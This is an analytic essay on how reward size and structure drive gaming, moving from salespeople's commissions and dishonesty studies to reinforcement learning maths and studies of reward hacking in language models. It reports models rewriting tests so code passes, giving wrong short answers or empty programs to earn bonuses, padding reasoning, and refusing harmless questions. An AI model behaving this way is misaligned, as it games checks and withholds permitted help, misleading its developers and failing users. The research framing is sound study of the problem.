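Salespeople have much more money at stake than students do. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) examined a company that sold software to other businesses. Its commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, so salespeople could earn more by closing several deals in one quarter than by spreading them out.

Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of 2 percent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 percent on everything above that. The salesperson has already sold $1 million this quarter and is negotiating a $500,000 deal. The commission on it is $50,000 if it closes this quarter, but $10,000 if it closes as the first deal of the next.

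The salesperson can offer the customer 20 percent off to sign now. The deal then brings in $400,000 and earns the salesperson a $40,000 commission, still $30,000 more than they would earn by waiting. The company gives up $100,000 of revenue and pays a larger commission for a deal it might have closed a few weeks later at full price.

Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The resulting mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue, which was about as much as it paid in commissions, according to the economics blog Managerial Econ (2013).

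According to the same account, 75 percent of sales fell on the last day of a quarter and 5 percent on the first. Some of the last-day concentration may be due to customers who had learned to wait for the discounts, rather than to salespeople. The price differences are more informative because they depended on whether the salesperson stood to gain from closing the deal.

The commission was meant to reward selling more software, but salespeople could raise it by selling the same software at a lower price on a different day. The deals were real, so salespeople could game the commission without claiming anything false, and a larger commission would not have made them feel more dishonest.

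The structure of the commission mattered as well as its size. Managerial Econ recommends a single commission rate for all sales. At a flat rate of 6 percent, a $500,000 deal earns $30,000 in either quarter, so a salesperson gains nothing by moving it, even if the rate is doubled. Under the accelerating scheme, doubling both rates would double the $40,000 gain from closing early at full price.

### A small payment compared with none

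The experiments above compare payments of different sizes. Introducing a payment where there was none can have a different effect, because it may change how people think about the task. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that people paid very little could put in less effort than people paid nothing, although larger payments increased effort. The German apprentices who took more days off when offered an attendance bonus may have responded similarly.

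These results concern effort, not gaming, and a person who stops trying may also stop bothering to cheat. But they give reason not to assume that a reward's effect shrinks steadily as the reward falls to zero. A title with no money can motivate people more than a title with fifty cents, if the fifty cents makes them think of the task as badly paid work.

### How reliable the evidence is

Research on dishonesty has been unusually unreliable. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in Gerlach and colleagues' review. He estimated that only 38 percent of the statistically significant studies would produce a significant result again if repeated exactly, with an uncertainty range of 26 to 49 percent. Of the 61 articles with several tests, 11 had results too uniform to be believable.

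The main cause seems to be publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than others. About 69 percent of the published tests were significant, but Bartoš estimates that only about 8 percent of all tests run, published or not, were significant. The 8 percent figure is very uncertain because it depends on unpublished results. He also chose and recorded the tests alone, though replacing a quarter of them with simulated results from sound studies changed his conclusions little.

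Publication bias favours studies that find an effect, so it could exaggerate the increase in lying at higher stakes in sender-receiver games or in Kajackaite and Gneezy's experiment. It is less likely to explain why cheating stays level as stakes rise in die-roll studies, particularly since many of those studies were about something else and used whatever payment was convenient. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of bias in almost every measure of dishonesty, and the usual corrections raised their estimate for sender-receiver games but lowered it for die rolls.

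Fraud is a separate problem. Bartoš mentions a series of allegations and retractions, and Rahwan notes that some influential findings about honesty rested on fabricated data. A few fabricated data sets could hardly explain a result found across 90 studies, but they could seriously weaken a conclusion that depends on one or two.

Averages over very different studies can also mislead, and *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023) criticised Gerlach and colleagues' review for this. One article in the review tested whether people would lie about a coin flip to win a Lindt chocolate, under three conditions in each of 16 countries. The reviewers counted it as 48 of their 163 coin-flip experiments. Counting it once would raise the average share of liars in coin-flip tasks from 30 to 35 percent.

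About 18 percent of people lied for the chocolate. The small prize may not explain why this is lower than the average for all coin-flip tasks, because the chocolate study also differed from the others in its participants and instructions, and some people may not have wanted the chocolate. Gerlach and colleagues replied that their main comparison between coin flips and die rolls held after several corrections, and agreed that controlled experiments are the best way to identify causes. Experiments that assign the payment at random, such as the one with 2,015 online workers, are therefore better evidence about the effect of stakes than comparisons between laboratories.

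Even if the die-roll findings are reliable, they may not apply to leaderboards. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six knowingly lies, but an employee who leaves an agent running overnight on a pointless task has really used the tokens, so the count is accurate and there is no lie to feel bad about. If the reason people don't lie more for larger payments is that they would feel worse about it, larger rewards for padding a true count should produce more gaming, as larger commissions and prize spreads seem to.

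An experiment could test this by including both tasks. Some participants would report a private die roll, and others could raise an accurate count by pressing a key that did nothing useful. Payments in both groups would range from a few cents to $50. If moral reluctance explains why cheating doesn't increase with the payment, gaming should rise with the payment in the key-pressing group and stay roughly constant in the die-roll group.

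## How reward size enters reinforcement learning

If people don't lie more for larger payments, it may be because taking more feels worse. An agent in training has no such reluctance, but if it only maximises its reward, the absolute size of the reward still makes no difference to how much gaming occurs.

### Why absolute size cancels out

Suppose an agent receives a reward R_t at step t. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the agent's objective is the average discounted total,

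J(π) = E[γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …].

If we multiply every reward by the same positive number k, each policy's total J(π) becomes kJ(π), so the policy with the highest total stays the same. Rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 therefore give the same best policy as rewards of 1,000 and 2,000.

Training only approximates the best policy, so the scale of the rewards can affect the result. In the policy-gradient methods that Yang and colleagues describe, each update is proportional to the rewards that follow an action. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes each update ten times as large, as raising the learning rate tenfold would. A run of fixed length might then get closer to the best policy, or become unstable. Many algorithms remove most of this effect by dividing rewards by their standard deviation.

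### The price of changing the policy

The reference policy in a KL penalty is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces response y, and r(y) the reward for that response. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that the new policy produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the price of moving away from the reference. It is unrelated to the β in the model of lying.

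At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. This means that r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every response, and rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. Physicists call the formula the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

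Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit in one response out of 1,000, and the exploit earns a fixed amount more than any other response. The best policy uses it this often:

| Extra reward for the exploit | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 95.7% |
| 0.3 | 28.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.05, raising the extra reward from 0.1 to 0.5 produces about 130 times as much gaming. In the b/c model, without a status value, five times the reward produced only five times as much gaming.

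The jump occurs where the extra reward begins to exceed the penalty. If the reference policy uses an exploit with probability p, the penalty for using it every time is β ln(1/p), which is about 0.35 in the first column. An extra reward of 0.1 is smaller than that, but 0.5 is larger. An exploit's rarity under the reference policy does little to prevent it, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For an exploit that the reference policy uses once in a million responses, the penalty is about 0.69, only twice as large.

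Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the absolute size of rewards matters again unless the designers raise β in proportion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the original model.

Researchers often set β very low. In the training runs below with a reported β, the value was between 0.0005 and 0.04. When β is 0.001, raising an exploit's probability from one in a thousand to certainty incurs a penalty of only 0.007 points. Comparing this penalty with the reward is only roughly valid when the algorithm rescales rewards first, but a penalty that small would stop few exploits. The formula also describes only the best policy, and training may take a long time to approach it.

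### A small reward that repeats

Rewards also compete with each other, and an agent can collect some of them more than once. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, a boat-racing agent. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

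In a simplified race, a boat can either hit a 1-point target every 10 steps forever, or head for a finish line that pays 50 points at step 100 and ends the episode. The loop is worth

γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰),

and the finish is worth 50γ¹⁰⁰.

| Discount factor γ | Value of looping | Value of finishing | Points per target at which looping wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 18.3 | 1.9 |
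| 0.999 | 99.5 | 45.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.9999 | 999.5 | 49.5 | 0.05 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best policy finishes the race. With γ = 0.999, it circles forever to hit targets, although the reward for each target is a fiftieth of the reward for finishing. With γ = 0.9999, it circles forever even if each target is worth only a thousandth of the finish.

Multiplying all the points by ten would not change any of these choices, but adding the same amount to every step could. With γ = 0.99, an extra point per step adds 99 to the discounted return of a boat that circles forever and about 63 to that of a boat that stops at step 100. The total would then be about 108 for circling and about 81 for finishing, so circling would become the best policy.

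Language model training usually sets γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues, because responses have a limited length. That limit also rules out an endless loop, but a reward that depends on length can still produce padding. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the reward depended partly on how long the model reasoned. After enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. The incentive to write more was stronger when accuracy was low. The researchers reduced the padding with a penalty for repeated phrases, which worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response.

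### When added rewards are harmless

Designers often add small rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping, because an agent learns slowly if the only reward comes at the end. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) give the boat's targets as an example and warn that shaping can change the best policy unless the added rewards are "potential-based".

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the theorem behind this warning in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add the reward

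F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policies with the added reward are then exactly the best policies without it.

The proof works because the added rewards cancel. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it loses by leaving it one step later. If the final state has a potential of zero, or the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the added rewards change every policy's total by the same amount.

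Suppose the boat's target has a potential of 1, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Arriving at the target adds 0.99 to the reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.99. Circling therefore earns nothing extra, even if the target's potential is a million.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment can safely add only rewards of this form. The form of a shaping reward therefore matters much more than its size. But the theorem applies only to added rewards. In the boat race, the points for targets were the game's own score, so circling would have remained the best policy after any potential-based addition.

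The theorem also doesn't help much with the length and format bonuses common in language-model training. With γ = 1, a potential-based reward adds the same total to every complete response to a prompt, but a bonus for short responses is meant to give them more reward than long ones.

### Finding the exploit

Training cannot reinforce an exploit that never occurs in a rollout, no matter how large its reward would be. If each rollout has a 0.001 chance of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one of n rollouts contains it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1.6 percent for 16 rollouts and 6.2 percent for 64, regardless of the size of the reward.

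*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a run in which researchers trained a model for 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each. The only reward was another language model's verdict, and there was no KL penalty. The judge was a positive control, so the researchers had reason to expect exploitation. But they had not seeded the model with exploits beforehand, and only 5 of its 76,800 responses used one.

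Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems in *SimHack*. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the real tests or satisfied a weaker check that a loophole exposed. In one version, the model could write its own function for running the tests. In another, it could see a few example tests and hard-code their answers. The exploit and an honest solution earned the same reward, so any difference in gaming had to come from something other than reward size.

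Deng and colleagues measured how many training steps passed before at least half of the rollouts were hacks. For the same starting model, the number of steps depended on the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate and the order of the problems. More rollouts could make hacking occur earlier, probably because rare exploits turned up sooner. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it occur earlier. The researchers suggest that this order left the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions competed with the exploit. Four problem orders that they designed and selected with a simulator delayed hacking by 96.6 percent on average, compared with four ordinary orders.

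Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach the halfway mark sooner. In another example, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores, to every response that contained the word "absolutely". The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't.

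| Training step | Responses with "absolutely", without reasoning | Responses with "absolutely", with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model used the word less at first but exploited the bonus much sooner. At step 70, the two models differed fivefold in gaming for the same reward, but after 100 steps they were almost identical. The researchers tried only one size of bonus, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus a tenth the size would have had the same effect more slowly.

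An exploit also has to work when the model tries it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that began by rewriting the tests for their code. For about the first ten steps, most attempts failed because the models' own solutions couldn't pass the rewritten tests. The models then returned to honest solutions until about step 25, when they began rewriting the tests successfully. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions. The researchers think the honest phase may have taught the models enough about passable code to make the exploit work.

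Some exploits are close to what a model already does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted six biases in judges. Models tended to exploit biases about tone and word choice early and a bias towards self-praise later. The researchers link the timing to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

Poor exploration can also keep an agent gaming its reward if the honest strategy is harder to find than the exploit. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, language models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy quickly, but they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Exploits can interrupt honest learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the models' true performance stopped improving or fell at about the time they began to cheat.

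### Runs that vary the weight

The obvious experiment is to change the size of one exploitable bonus, keep everything else the same and measure the hack rate. Few published training runs from 2025 or 2026 do this.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of no more than 4,000 tokens earned a length bonus of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 points, depending on the run. In a second set of runs, a response received the bonus only if it was also correct.

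The following results are for GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several rollouts for the same problem. The over-length share is an average across five problem sets, the hardest of which is AIME.

| Length bonus | Over-length, any short response paid | Over-length, only correct ones paid | AIME accuracy, any short response paid | AIME accuracy, only correct ones paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
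| Before training | 54.2% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 10.7% | 50.2% | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 14.6% | 51.2% | 55.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 17.1% | 52.1% | 56.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 20.2% | 53.3% | 56.8% |

When the model could earn the bonus even with a wrong answer, cutting the bonus to a quarter barely changed how thoroughly the model pursued it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever its weight. When the model also had to answer correctly to earn the bonus, the weight had a steady effect.

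A simple calculation may explain the difference. Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1, and a long response to some problem is correct 60 percent of the time and a short one 40 percent. If every short response also earns a bonus w, short responses average 0.4 + w and long ones 0.6, so short responses earn more whenever w is above 0.2, as it is for all four weights. If short responses earn the bonus only when they are correct, short responses average 0.4(1 + w) and earn more only when w is above 0.5. Some of the four weights are above 0.5 and some are below. The first set of runs may therefore have shown no effect because even the smallest bonus was too large, and a bonus of 0.05 or 0.01 would be a better test.

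The over-length share doesn't measure hacking, because the designers wanted short responses. Shorter responses defeat the designers' purpose only when the model gives up correct answers to produce them. By that standard, the weight of the bonus may have mattered in the first set of runs too. AIME accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points with the largest bonus and by 2.1 with the smallest, and the drop shrank by about a point with each reduction in the bonus. The test has only 30 problems, though, so the trend could be noise.

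*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for an exploit instead of the reward. Its model watched videos and named the emotions it detected. The model listed far too many emotions because the scoring formula ignored synonyms, so extra words could match the correct labels with little effect on the score otherwise. The researchers tried three penalties for using more emotion words than the correct answer contained. If the model gave six words where the answer had three, the mildest penalty multiplied its score by about 0.61, the middle one by 0.5 and the strictest by 0.25.

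All three penalties stopped the padding, although the strictest also caused the reward to deteriorate during training. The model scored 68.39 on the test without a penalty and 68.05 under the mildest one. Padding was worth perhaps a third of a point out of 100, and the model padded its answers when there was no penalty. The paper reports only whether overlong answers occurred, so it can't show whether stricter penalties reduced them further.

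### Reward design and model size

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied both the reward and the model size. They trained four Qwen3-VL models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same family judged how many responses were hacks, such as refusing a harmless question or giving a generic answer. The judge's biases may have affected the measured rates.

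The outcome-only reward checked little more than whether the model had refused. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points, and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 points, and refusing it lost 1.5. The second reward included a bonus of up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. The third also gave points for naming things in the image and deducted points for unsupported words.

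| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and image words | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The outcome-only reward encourages refusal because a mistake about a risky question lowers the reward twice as much as a mistake about a harmless one. If a model estimates the chance that a question is risky as q, refusing earns more on average when 6q > 3(1 − q), which means q is above one third. Multiplying all the points by ten would not change that threshold. Larger models may hack less partly because they are better at telling which questions are risky, so they are unsure about fewer of them.

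A very small reward term can also determine what kind of answer scores best. Every version of the reward deducted 0.01 points per word. Under the outcome-only reward, a careful answer to a harmless question and an irrelevant answer both earned 1.5 points before this deduction, and nothing else in that reward distinguished good answers from bad ones. A 100-word answer lost a full point and a six-word answer lost 0.06, so the highest-scoring answer was a few words about anything.

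When Yao and colleagues included borderline questions, the smallest model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward rose from 42.6 to 48.1 percent. That reward gave 2 points for refusing a borderline question and 0.5 for answering it. The second reward gave more points for answering than for refusing. It therefore changed both which response scored higher and by how much, and it also added the reference answer. The study is good evidence that reward design affects hacking, but it can't isolate the effect of reward size.

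Adding points for image words made hacking slightly more common at every model size, since a model could earn them by mentioning objects without using the image to answer. In a separate task about charts, Yao and colleagues had another model check whether answers relied on the image, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They attribute the drop to the more reliable check, but the task was also different.

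They also tested an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and took away 1 point for most other responses. Any response with "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, which made the 5-point sentence easier to find. With a KL penalty of 0.04, raising a response's probability from one in a thousand to certainty would incur a penalty of about 0.28 points, far less than the 6-point difference between the exact sentence and most other responses. Between 48 and 53 percent of responses were hacks under GRPO, compared with 67 to 68 percent under RLOO, a related algorithm. Yao and colleagues think GRPO was less affected because it rescales rewards within each group, which weakens extreme ones. Even a model that refused everything would have a hack rate below 100 percent, because the judge did not count a correct refusal of a risky question as a hack.

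## How normalisation in training enlarges small rewards

Rescaling rewards within each group can make a tiny reward affect training as much as a large one. The same rescaling may have weakened Yao and colleagues' extreme reward.

The rescaling is part of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, GRPO goes through four steps:

1. Sample a group of rollouts from the current model and score each one.
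2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they are spread.
4. Use the result as the rollout's advantage.

Steps 2 and 3 are group normalisation. The division is used because it emphasises the differences between rollouts. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques, this keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. If one rollout in eight solves a problem and earns 1 point, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it.

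### A bonus of one hundredth of a point

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the requested format earns a bonus of 0.01. All eight rollouts get the question wrong, but one of them uses the format. The mean reward is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is 0.003307, so the rollout with the bonus has an advantage of

(0.01 − 0.00125)/0.003307 ≈ 2.65.

A bonus of 1 point instead of 0.01 would make the mean and the standard deviation 100 times as large, and the advantage would still be 2.65. If only one rollout in a group of n earns a reward, that rollout's advantage is √(n − 1), whatever the size of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, which would give an advantage of 7.9.

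Now suppose that four of the eight rollouts are correct, and that one of the four failures earns the bonus. The standard deviation is about 0.5. The failure with the bonus has an advantage of −0.985 and the other failures have −1.005, a gap of only 0.02. When all eight rollouts failed, the gap was 3.02, about 150 times as large.

A small reward therefore dominates where the main reward doesn't vary, which happens on questions the model always gets wrong or always gets right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general pattern that advantages get larger as the rewards in a group vary less.

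Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. A lead of a millionth of a point therefore counts as much as a lead of a million points.

DeepMind's early Atari agents, in the mid-2010s, learned from clipped rewards, which counted every gain in a game's score as 1 and every loss as −1. Clipping let the researchers use the same learning rate for games with very different scores, but the agents could not tell a small gain from a large one. Unlike clipping, group normalisation makes a reward's effect on training depend on what the other rollouts earned.

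### When the division changes which behaviour wins

Group normalisation multiplies rewards by a different number in each group, rather than by the same number throughout, so it can change which behaviour training favours.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one short guess, which is always wrong but earns a brevity bonus of 0.01. The other seven are serious attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of earning 1 point. An attempt earns 0.05 on average, five times as much as the guess. If training only subtracts the group's mean reward, the guess has an average advantage of −0.035, and training discourages guessing.

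The division reverses the result. In 70 percent of such groups, all seven attempts fail and the guess has an advantage of 2.65. In most of the others, one attempt succeeds and the guess has an advantage of about −0.35. The guess's average advantage over all groups is +1.73, so training encourages guessing.

In this example, guessing does better than attempting on any question that an attempt solves less than about a fifth of the time. As guessing spreads, each group also contains fewer attempts that could succeed, so groups with no correct answer become more common. Easier questions favour real attempts, so a model trained on both easy and hard questions would not necessarily end up guessing.

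Forecasting is a tested example of the same kind of reversal. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening. Four rollouts forecast 90 percent and four forecast 92 percent, and each receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for forecasting 92 percent is 0.0036 smaller if the event happens and 0.0364 larger if it doesn't. On average, the honest forecast of 90 percent has a penalty 0.0004 smaller, because the 92 percent forecast's one large loss in ten outweighs its nine small gains.

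Group normalisation makes the gains and the loss equally large, because the better four forecasts always have an advantage of +1 and the worse four −1. The overconfident forecasts therefore have an average advantage of +0.8, so training pushes the model towards more extreme probabilities.

*AlphaBet* (2026) tested this by training the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with and without the division, under two scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and scored progressively worse under both rules. The accuracy of its top forecast did not change significantly.

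### The constant in the denominator

If every rollout earns the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and dividing by it is impossible. Programmers therefore add a small constant to the denominator, which also limits how far training can enlarge an extremely small reward.

The constant is 0.0001 in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and 0.000001 in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026). If one rollout in eight earns a bonus and the others earn nothing, these constants give the following advantages.

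| Bonus | Advantage, constant 0.0001 | Advantage, constant 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| 0.001 | 2.03 | 2.64 |
| 0.0001 | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| 0.00001 | 0.08 | 2.03 |

The constant makes little difference until the standard deviation is almost as small as the constant, so a designer who picks a bonus of 0.01 or 0.001 to be cautious gets little protection from the small size.

### Measured and derived amplification

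Gwak and Ritter trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 30 competition problems without giving it the answers. The model answered each problem eight times, and the training program treated the most common answer as correct. A response earned 1 point if it matched that answer and lost 1 point if it didn't. Matching responses also gained or lost up to 0.05 points based on a measure of the model's uncertainty as it wrote, such as its confidence in each token.

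The limit of 0.05 ensured that an agreeing response always earned more than a disagreeing one. But it did not keep the smaller reward's influence small. Let b be a response's uncertainty score, measured before the program multiplies it by a coefficient λ, which was 0.1. If all eight responses agree, the 1 point is the same for everyone and drops out when the mean is subtracted, which leaves

advantage = (b − mean of b)/(standard deviation of b + ε/λ),

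where ε is the small constant. The coefficient now appears only beside ε, so it nearly cancels. If b has a standard deviation of 0.2, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the limit from 0.05 points to 0.0005 but shrinks the advantages by only about half a percent.

The coefficient doesn't cancel in groups where some responses disagree. If four agree and four don't, the uncertainty measure can make the advantages of two agreeing responses differ by only about 0.1.

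The model would have learned nothing from a unanimous group without the extra reward, which gave the group advantages of ordinary size even if all eight responses agreed on a wrong answer. Amplifying a small reward can still be useful. Gwak and Ritter found that one version of the reward raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests by 2.08 percentage points compared with training on majority agreement alone.

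Li, Jiang and colleagues studied models that recommend films, books or music in reply to requests on Reddit. Several people usually answered each request, and few of them named the same titles. One way to score a model's list is to give each title a reward equal to the share of people who named it. If 40 people replied, a title named by one of them gets a reward of 0.025, and a title named by all of them gets 1.

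Suppose that only one of the eight lists in a group earns anything at a given position. Its advantage there is 2.47 in both cases, so one person's vote counts as much as forty. (The figure is lower than 2.65 because the researchers used the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.)

In one run that combined this averaged reward with group normalisation, the KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. That run trained Llama-3.2-3B with no control on list length. With a length control, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally on the averaged reward and did about as well as it did on a reward of 0 or 1. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the fortyfold amplification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome. The two runs used different models as well as different length rules, so we can't tell from them how much of the drift came from the amplification.

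Another set of their runs gives somewhat better evidence. They sampled requests in proportion to the number of replies and varied how many people's answers they averaged. When they scaled rewards over the whole batch, recommendations improved as they included more people. With group normalisation, performance on the validation requests improved up to four people, then fell when they included everyone. They think the likely explanation is that group normalisation amplified the differences between rewards, which become smaller when more people's answers are averaged.

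The division can also amplify noise. If a reward model gives eight equally good essays slightly different scores by chance, dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of about 1, and training reinforces whichever essays scored higher. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved performance when rewards were finely graded and noisy. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were error-free scores of 0 or 1 for mathematics.

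### When amplification becomes reward hacking

None of these results is evidence of reward hacking. Amplifying a small reward leads to reward hacking only if the model can earn the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Amplifying a bonus for putting the final answer in a box mostly produces boxed answers, but amplifying a bonus for short responses can produce guesses if the model gets the bonus whether or not its response is correct.

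In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, adding an easier second reward to the reward for correctness. In nearly every setting, the models gave up correct answers to earn the easier reward. One model, given a bonus for responses under 200 tokens, answered a question about remainders in eight tokens, with a wrong number and no working. Models given a bonus for fast programs wrote programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

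Lowering the weight of the second reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Group normalisation would help explain this, since a lower weight makes no difference in groups where every rollout fails the main task. It may also be part of the reason that, in the earlier result, a length bonus of 0.25 shortened responses almost as much as a bonus of 1.

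But the division can't be the only cause. Li, Woo and colleagues analysed a simplified case with two equally weighted rewards and found the same collapse without the division. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity point and never the correctness point, while a long attempt is correct 90 percent of the time and never earns the brevity point. The guess earns 1 and the attempt averages 0.9, so guessing is the better policy. Their proof covers only equal weights, so it leaves open whether a very small second reward would cause a collapse without the division.

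*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compared hack rates with and without the division. A weak check scored the model's responses, and a stronger check audited some of them. One correction gave the audited responses extra weight to represent the unaudited ones. With this correction, hacking levelled off at 0.82 percent without the division and 19.06 percent with it.

This large difference comes from one run and doesn't involve a small bonus. The extra weights probably increased the standard deviation, so dividing by it weakened the correction. Another correction in the same experiments suppressed hacking with or without the division, although the model gave more correct answers when the division was left out.

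### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because they were concerned that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), also stops dividing by the length of the response, which had penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. In the example with eight failures, Dr. GRPO gives the rollout with the 0.01 bonus an advantage of 0.00875 instead of 2.65.

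Training makes slower progress on hard questions when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that with rewards of 0 or 1, the size of the update is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. σ is 0.33 when one rollout in eight succeeds and 0.5 when four do, so the harder question's update is 66 percent as large as the easier one's with the division and 44 percent as large without it. In a simulation with 6,000 simplified problems, GRPO, which divides by σ, improved success on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, which doesn't, stalled.

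Designers can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains many questions. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the 0.01 bonus produces an advantage of 0.02. The bonus's effect stays small as long as the main reward varies somewhere in the batch. If the model fails almost every question, the batch's standard deviation is tiny too, and the effect becomes large again.

In the recommendation experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with group normalisation found 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more of the titles that people had recommended than one trained with batch scaling. There was no clear difference with larger models.

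Using only rewards of 0 or 1 also removes the problem. In a group of eight, the sample standard deviation of such rewards is either zero or between 0.354 and 0.535, so the division can't enlarge one group's rewards much more than another's. This works only if the total reward is 0 or 1, so adding a 0.01 format bonus to a correctness reward of 0 or 1 brings the small differences back.

A reward of 0 or 1 also can't express degrees, so a film that one person recommended counts as much as a film that everyone recommended. The model learns nothing from many groups, because every rollout in the group earns the same reward. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that this would happen in 44 percent of groups of eight. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one run with groups of four in which it happened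 in 69 percent of groups.

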